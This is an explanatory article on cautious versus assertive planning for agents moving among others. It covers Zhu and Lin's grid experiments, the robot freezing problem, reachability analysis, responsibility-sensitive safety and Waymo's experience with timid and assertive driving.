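A planner that never updated its belief scored best against the chaser on the 12-by-12 map, with 7.28. It keeps its distance because it assumes every neighbour could be heading anywhere. Like the safe-agent, it did worse against rational opponents (8.90). In one of Zhu and Lin's case studies, a planner of this kind gets stuck in a crowd because it never learns that a stopped agent has stopped.

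### Why the enhanced version fails among copies of itself

On the largest map, 50 enhanced safe-agents scored 209 on average, while 50 plain safe-agents scored 77. Zhu and Lin do not explain the difference, but the scores and their spreads suggest that collisions caused it.

In self-play, a single collision seems to give the whole group the maximum score, since 20 agents that ignored one another scored exactly 144 in every run. The 50 enhanced agents averaged 209.15, with a standard deviation of 82.39 across runs. Those figures are consistent with about three quarters of the runs scoring 256 and the rest averaging about 65.

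The plain safe-agents apparently never collided in 500 runs. Their standard deviation was 5.30, and a single collision, counted as 256, would have raised it to at least 8. Their average of 77 is more than three times the shortest possible 23, so many of them must have spent a long time waiting.

This is probably because the enhanced version's extra fact is true only of agents that have arrived. A safe-agent that stands still may just be waiting for another agent.

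Suppose the three-row grid has seven columns. One enhanced agent is at *b3* with its goal at *b7*, and another is at *b5* with its goal at *b1*. Neither will step to *b4*, because the other could step there too, so both wait. After the same delay, each decides that the other is an obstacle. For each agent, one of the shortest paths around the other begins with a step to *b4*. If both take that step, they collide.

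Such a mistake is rare for any one pair, but 50 agents form 1,225 pairs. If each pair had a 1 in 900 chance of colliding during a run, independently of the rest, about three quarters of runs would contain a collision. In self-play with four agents, which form only six pairs, the enhanced version did much better than the plain one, at 11.59 against 27.45, but with 20 agents it was already worse than the plain one.

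A random delay before treating an agent as an obstacle would probably prevent many of these collisions, because two waiting agents would seldom start moving together. The same weakness could appear among strangers if agents could set off again after arriving. Zhu and Lin mention agents that come and go as a subject for future work.

### Computing time

The safe-agent's other advantage is speed. The table gives the average time in seconds to compute one plan. All methods except the neural networks ran on a small desktop computer.

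| Planner | 2 agents, 8 × 8 | 4 agents, 12 × 12 | 20 agents, 18 × 18 | 50 agents, 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores others | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 | 0.013 |
| Safe-agent | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.0050 | 0.015 |
| Follows imagined joint paths | 0.12 | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.060 |
| Freezes the belief and solves exactly | 3.4 | too large | too large | too large |
| Searches every move, estimating with joint paths | 76.5 | 36.7 | too large | too large |
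| Monte Carlo tree search, better version | 3.9 | 4.3 | 31.6 | 219 |

Zhu and Lin label the last set of times "Random", but the order and the size of the figures fit the 50-agent map.

The full search is slow because it needs so many estimates. Looking two steps ahead with two agents gives 625 positions, and the planner computes ten sets of joint paths for each. At about 12 milliseconds per set, one move takes more than a minute.

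On the largest map, Monte Carlo tree search took more than 14,000 times as long as the safe-agent and still scored worse. Tree search would need well over an hour of computation for a route of 23 steps. The safe-agent is fast because it checks each neighbour separately. With 49 other agents, it checks at most 49 × 5 × 5 = 1,225 pairs of moves, while all 50 agents together have about 10^35 possible combinations of moves.

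The safe-agent therefore won on the large maps partly because the other planners ran out of time. On the largest map, the tree search simulated only 100 lines of play per move and used two sets of joint paths for each estimate. A faster computer would help the tree search and leave the safe-agent's play unchanged, but the work grows so quickly with the number of agents that faster hardware alone would not make a full search practical.

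### Do safe-agents do well "in most cases"?

Zhu and Lin conclude that safe-agents perform sufficiently well in most cases. Whether their results support this depends on the version of the safe-agent, how collisions are scored, and which other agents are present.

The results have large standard deviations. On the largest map with rational opponents, the enhanced safe-agent averaged 74.60 with a standard deviation of 78.27, because most single runs end either in a fairly short route or at the maximum of 256. The average over 500 runs is uncertain by only about 3.5, so the lead over tree search, which scored 119.26, is real.

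Many of the smaller differences are no more than twice their margin of uncertainty. If we count those as ties, the enhanced safe-agent matched or beat the best planner in nine of the ten cases against rational or malicious opponents. Among those ten, it did worse only against the single chaser on the 12-by-12 map, where it scored 7.75 to the best planner's 7.28. In self-play it did worse in all five cases. The plain safe-agent matched or beat the best planner in only six of fifteen cases, and in none against rational opponents. The claim therefore holds for the enhanced version among strangers, but an engineer who expected many vehicles to run the same program would have reason to choose the plain version.

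A crash counts as the maximum route length, which is 7 or 8 times the average shortest path on the three smaller maps and 11 to 13 times on the two larger ones. This penalty favours caution where the map is crowded, but it would have to be much smaller to change the result against chasers. On the smallest map, the planner that ignores others collided in roughly three runs in ten, and it would have matched the safe-agent only if the penalty had been less than about eight steps instead of 32.

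A larger problem is that the score counts a crash and a failure to arrive as equally bad, which might be reasonable for a delivery robot but not for a car. Zhu and Lin found that the safe-agents take longer routes and collide less often than the others, so the safe-agents would look better if crashes counted for more.

Safe-agents still fail. Based on its score, the enhanced version collided or ran out of time in up to a fifth or a quarter of its runs on the largest map with rational opponents. The planner that ignores others did far worse, failing in about two thirds of its runs, but the enhanced version's failure rate would still be unacceptable on a road.

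The opponents are the weakest part of the evidence. The chasers only sometimes chase, and they head straight for the controlled agent without cutting it off or working together. None of the opponents tries to stop the agent from arriving, although one could easily stop a plain safe-agent by standing still in the middle of a passage three cells wide, as in the example above. An opponent could also stand still until the enhanced version came past, then step into it. Nobody has trained an opponent to beat a safe-agent, and the experiments with KataGo suggest that such an opponent might find weaknesses that the chasers missed.

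The rational opponents, apart from the safe-agents among them, also ignore the controlled agent, so they never make room for it or take advantage of its caution, though human drivers do both.

### Later work

MARP, the test bed, is public, and its developers describe it as still in development. No later study seems to have compared planners on it, so the results above come from a single set of experiments. Research on related problems has continued.

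*Situational Awareness for Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Interactions Under Uncertainty* (2025) also studies one controlled agent crossing a grid among uncontrolled ones. The controlled agent sees only the cells within a certain distance and records each as empty or occupied, without distinguishing a wall from another agent. The other agents follow fixed rules and do not react to it, which is also the main limitation of Zhu and Lin's opponents.

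*Multi-Agent Path Finding Among Dynamic Uncontrollable Agents with Statistical Safety Guarantees* (2025) plans routes for a fleet rather than a single agent, in a space shared with agents the planner doesn't control. Its statistical safety guarantee is weaker than ruling out every collision those agents could cause, but it leaves the planner more routes to choose from.

In *Planning with Quantized Opponent Models*, Yu, Su and Lu (2025) argue that methods with hand-written opponent types scale poorly. Zhu and Lin's list has 818 types for each opponent on the largest map, and a chaser fits none of them. Yu and colleagues' belief-based planner instead learns a short list of types and updates the probability of each during play. The learned list could include chasers if the planner had met some in training. But it would have the same problem as a hand-written list against a kind of opponent that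 nobody had foreseen, whereas the safe-agent's rule does not depend on any list.

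## What does worst-case planning cost robots and cars?

On Zhu and Lin's grids, cautious planning led to longer routes. A robot in a crowd or a car in traffic that stops out of caution can also get in other people's way, and sometimes put itself in danger.

### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied what they call the *freezing robot problem*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

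The obvious cause of freezing is uncertainty about where people will move. A simple planner predicts each person's path from their current speed and direction, with a margin of error that grows every second. Someone who walks at up to 1 metre per second could be anywhere within 4 metres after four seconds, a circle of about 50 square metres. A few such circles cover a room. A worst-case planner freezes soonest because it treats every point in a circle as occupied.

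Many researchers have therefore tried to shrink the circles with better models of how people walk. In his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that this cannot be enough. Even if the planner knows exactly where everybody will walk, their paths take up floor space, and a large enough crowd leaves no free route. Some sparse crowds cause the same problem. Three friends who walk shoulder to shoulder down a corridor leave no gap, so the robot has to go around them. In one cafeteria run, a robot that tried to keep out of people's way hit a wall.

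People get through crowds because they make room for one another. A group of friends would step apart for someone approaching, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot predict this, however accurately it forecasts each person's movement. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise concludes that a robot needs a model of how people and robots jointly avoid collisions.

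Assuming that everybody will give way would be worse, since the robot would push through the crowd. Trautman instead treats the robot as one more walker and predicts all the paths together. His planner starts from separate predictions for each person. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

1 − α exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two walkers, *h* sets the safety margin, and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of *h*, and 0.99 at three times that distance. Combinations of paths in which the people and the robot move around one another therefore remain likely, and the robot follows its own path from the most likely combination. If somebody keeps walking straight at the robot, the new observations outweigh the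 expectation that this person will give way, and the robot goes around.

### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this planner against others in 488 runs through a university cafeteria. The robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunch crowd, wearing a sun hat so that people would notice it. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was doing anything to avoid a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

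A planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs. Accounting for cooperation cut the figure to 28 per cent of 89 runs, and allowing for several possible destinations per person cut it to 19 per cent of 108. The planner without cooperation was less safe because it pessimistically expected nobody to make room, so it crept along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough.

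Another planner drove straight towards the goal and slowed or stopped whenever a collision looked likely. It was never unsafe, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre it could not get through and stood still until the crowd thinned. At most densities, the cooperative planner was nearly as fast as a person steering the robot by remote control, but it too became unreliable above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stand almost shoulder to shoulder.

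The operator always walked within a few metres of the robot, which may have made people more careful. The diners also had no reason to obstruct it, though one did so for fun. As the robot turned on the spot in search of a free path, he kept moving in front of it.

The robot in *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where it is likely to freeze or get in people's way and steers around that area, which reduced freezing by more than 80 per cent in difficult scenes. Results like these are hard to compare because, as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out, many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report how dense the simulated crowds were or test the robot in denser crowds than it was developed for.

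### Reachability: a pursuit game

To guarantee safety against any behaviour, engineers use *reachability analysis*. They treat a meeting between two vehicles as a pursuit in which the other driver tries to cause a collision and the robot tries to prevent it. They then compute the set of situations from which the other driver can force a collision no matter how well the robot drives.

*Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) sets up this game between a human-driven car and a robot car. A situation *z* describes the two cars relative to each other, and *l*(*z*) is how far they are from colliding. In short time steps, the calculation resembles minimax search:

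*V*ₖ₊₁(*z*) = min { *l*(*z*), max over *u* ( min over *d* of *V*ₖ(*z*′) ) }

Here *u* is the robot's steering and braking, *d* is the other driver's, and *z*′ is the situation a moment later. The calculation starts with *V*₀ = *l*. After enough steps, *V* is the minimum distance the robot can guarantee to keep from the other car. If *V* is zero or less, a hostile driver can force a crash. The exact method solves a differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, instead of taking steps.

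In this formula, the other driver chooses after the robot. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that real disturbances do not react this way. But the guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for whatever the robot does.

With reachability analysis, the robot can drive as it likes outside the dangerous set and needs to take evasive action only at the set's edge. A simpler test bars the robot from anywhere the other vehicle could reach. According to *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), that test is too cautious because it ignores the robot's ability to react later. Reachability analysis also detects traps several steps away, where a safe-agent that looks one step ahead can get stuck.

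Worst-case planning can take a lot of computing. If each car needs six numbers to describe its position and motion, a grid with only ten values per number has 10^12 cells for two cars. Engineers can shrink the grid by tracking only the cars' relative motion, and they can do the calculation in advance.

### A worked example: following another car

Two cars travel in one lane at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The follower travels 15 metres in the half second it takes to react. It then brakes at 6 metres per second squared and travels another 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres, so it needs 90 metres to stop.

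With good tyres on a dry road, the car ahead can brake at about 10 metres per second squared, but it still travels 45 metres before it stops. The follower therefore needs a gap of at least 90 − 45 = 45 metres. At any smaller gap, a hostile driver ahead can force a collision, so these situations belong to the dangerous set.

If the follower assumes the car ahead will never brake harder than 7.5, it needs a gap of only 30 metres. The last column of the table assumes every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap.

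| Hardest braking the follower allows for (m/s²) | The car ahead stops in | Gap needed | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (it could stop dead) | 0 m | 90 m | 1,140 |
| 10 | 45 m | 45 m | 2,160 |
| 7.5 | 60 m | 30 m | 3,090 |
| 6 | 75 m | 15 m | 5,400 |

Planning for the physical limit instead of the milder one reduces the lane's capacity by about 30 per cent, and planning for a car that could stop dead halves the remaining capacity.

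The milder assumption can lead to a crash. If the follower keeps a 30-metre gap and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the follower hits that car at about 48 km/h when it brakes at only 6 m/s². If the follower can also brake at 10 m/s² and does so, it stops with 15 metres to spare. The assumption about the other driver therefore matters less when the follower has some braking power in reserve.

The calculation comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their formula for the gap is

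*v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)² / 2*b* − *v*f² / 2*B*

or zero if this is negative. The follower's speed is *v*ᵣ and the front car's is *v*f, ρ is the reaction time, *b* is the follower's braking and *B* is the hardest braking it allows for. The term *a* covers a follower that is still speeding up when the danger begins. The table assumes that *a* is zero. An acceleration of 2 metres per second squared would add about 5 metres to every gap.

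A longer gap doesn't help with every danger. A car in the middle lane of a full motorway has neighbours on all sides, and it cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a rule against being in this position "amounts to staying in the parking lot". A car that shares the road has to make assumptions about other drivers, and researchers have tried several ways of choosing those assumptions.

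### Assuming the worst only when a collision is close

A full maximin planner assumes hostile behaviour at every step, so it slows down or takes a wide detour long before it meets anyone. In *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, Lo, Fernandez and colleagues restrict the worst-case assumption to *critical states*, the moments when a collision could happen. In other states, the planner uses an ordinary prediction of how people walk.

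The robot searches up to four seconds ahead in one-second steps. At each step it rules out any move that would let a pedestrian cause a collision by changing speed at up to 0.7 metres per second squared. Lo and colleagues define a collision as the robot passing within 0.8 metres of somebody while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second. The robot may therefore always creep forward, which keeps it from freezing.

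The researchers put a robot in a public atrium to see how people reacted to it. Some people shared the work of avoiding a collision, some kept well away, and some cut in front of the robot. The researchers then simulated all three kinds of pedestrian but gave the planner a model of only the cooperative kind, so that its predictions would often be wrong. The table gives the results of 20 trials in which the robot's path crossed those of three pedestrians. The delay is the extra time the robot took compared with going straight to the goal.

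| Planner | Average delay | Trials in which its first plan included slowing to 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the worst throughout | 4.95 s | 100% |
| Expects cooperation, slows when a collision is close | 3.35 s | 30% |
| Assumes the worst only at critical states | 3.22 s | 85% |

None of these planners collided, while one that expected cooperation and had no safety check collided in 70 per cent of trials. Assuming the worst case only in critical states cut the delay by 35 per cent compared with full maximin.

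Lo and colleagues' planner gained too little over the one with the simple safety check to mean much with 20 trials, but it moved more smoothly. Every planner had to slow to 0.3 metres per second at some point in every trial. The planner with the simple check had not planned to do so in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 15 per cent for Lo and colleagues' planner.

In *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces*, Lo, Alkoby and Stone guarantee only that the robot never comes too close to a person while moving faster than a safe speed. Somebody could still walk into the slow robot. The guarantee also fails if a pedestrian changes speed more sharply than the planner allows for. They exclude people who deliberately get in the robot's way, since these would have to be considered over a longer period.

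### Assuming that others are hostile for a few seconds

A careful driver allows for the possibility that an oncoming driver is looking at a phone, but does not expect that driver to try to hit them. *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2020) builds this idea into a planner. The planner models other drivers as trying to get as close as possible to its car for a short time, then returning to normal driving. It computes an equilibrium of the resulting general-sum game over a 15-second horizon.

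The longer the hostile phase, the more cautious the planner. With no hostile phase, it is an ordinary game-theoretic planner that assumes everyone will cooperate. If the phase lasted all 15 seconds, it would treat the others as adversaries throughout. Ganzfried's safe equilibrium instead limits how likely the others are to be hostile.

Chiu and colleagues simulated two scenes. In one, a car meets another on a two-lane road. With no hostile phase, it stays in its lane and relies on the other driver to avoid a crash. With a 5-second hostile phase, it swerves outwards. This small move puts any collision beyond the end of the hostile phase, so the imagined opponent gives up the attempt. In the other scene, a car crosses a junction while an oncoming car turns left and a pedestrian crosses the road. A hostile phase of one second is enough to make the car speed up and swerve to the right.

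An ordinary laptop solved each problem in less than 0.75 seconds. The car would follow its plan only briefly before computing a new one, so the hostile phase would always cover the next few seconds.

The method gives up the guarantee that reachability analysis provides. A driver who stays hostile for longer than the planner assumes can still cause a crash, and the solver finds only approximate equilibria that hold against small changes of plan. The evidence is also thin. The simulations show only the paths the planner predicts and don't test it against drivers who make their own decisions, and Chiu and colleagues didn't count collisions or measure delays. They suggest choosing the longest hostile phase that changes the normal route only slightly, which bases the phase's length on convenience rather than on how long drivers are really distracted.

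### Agreeing on what counts as reasonable

In the car-following example, somebody has to decide whether to allow for braking of 10 or 7.5. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, argue that regulators should set such numbers. Their model, *responsibility-sensitive safety*, is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It rests on five rules:

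1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Do not insist on the right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Each rule becomes a condition and a required response. Under the 7.5 limit, the follower may drive freely while the gap is more than 30 metres. If the gap falls below that, the follower has half a second to react and must then brake at 6 or more until the gap is safe again. Once stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe.

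The proof that this works is by induction over time. Before any collision, the gap must become unsafe. At that moment it is still just large enough for the required response to prevent a collision, and the response continues until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. The car can treat each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

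If every driver followed the rules and stayed within the agreed limits, there would be no accidents. Among ordinary drivers, the guarantee is only that the car will not cause one. Other vehicles can still hit it, and it can hit a car that brakes harder than the limit allows. The proof also assumes that the car has correct information about its surroundings, so errors by cameras and other sensors are not covered.

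The rules leave room for confident driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful car must never affect anyone else, because such a car could change lanes only when nobody had to slow down and would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the model as forbidding aggressive driving while permitting assertive driving, and notes that each society draws the line between the two for itself.

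A car can also use the rules to supervise a driving program that nobody has proved safe. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which this program drives until a condition fails. A simple controller then carries out the required response, and the program takes over again once the situation is clearly safe.

### Driverless taxis that were too timid

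Driverless taxis disrupt traffic when they are too passive, Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). He said Waymo had to make its cars "confidently assertive" to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco. In an excerpt reprinted by Human Progress, one rider recalled sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown, but now finds that they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver.

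SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported in June that Waymos had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, which most human drivers do although it is technically illegal. Federal regulators later opened an investigation into Waymos that allegedly passed stopped school buses, and schools in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations, according to MotorBiscuit. It isn't clear whether the new driving style contributed to the reported violations.

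Excessive caution caused problems again on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars sent requests at once that the requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

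Asking for help is a sensible precaution for one car, but it failed when the whole fleet needed help at once. A commentator at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped taxis were blocking one another. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if each car plans independently.

Waymo responded with an update that lets its cars cross such junctions "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reported. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

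Waymo was expanding to 15 American cities by August 2026. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company's cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* described one such case, in which two Waymos stayed at a traffic light for 50 minutes while a woman waited behind them.

Other failures went the opposite way. On 6 November 2026, police cars held back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco while officers cleared debris. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and fell back into line when officers closed the gap. California banned Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways that month after several incidents, and Waymo suspended interstate driving nationwide.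 Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that Waymo then recalled the fleet for a software update because the cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic.

No single caution setting would have prevented both kinds of failure. The car at the police line needed to recognise that the patrol cars were holding traffic back on purpose, and the cars in the blackout that dark signals were normal that day.

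The effect of assertive driving on safety is harder to judge. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* describes Waymo's own comparison of its cars with human drivers over more than 22 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco. The cars had proportionally fewer crashes that led to a police report, an injury or an inflated airbag, but the comparison predates the more assertive style.

It also covers too little driving for us to learn much about deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, or roughly 30 million miles, so on average they would have had fewer than one over the distance covered. A company would need about 30 billion miles to show by driving alone that its car is a thousand times safer, and in principle it would have to start again after every change to the software that makes the driving decisions.
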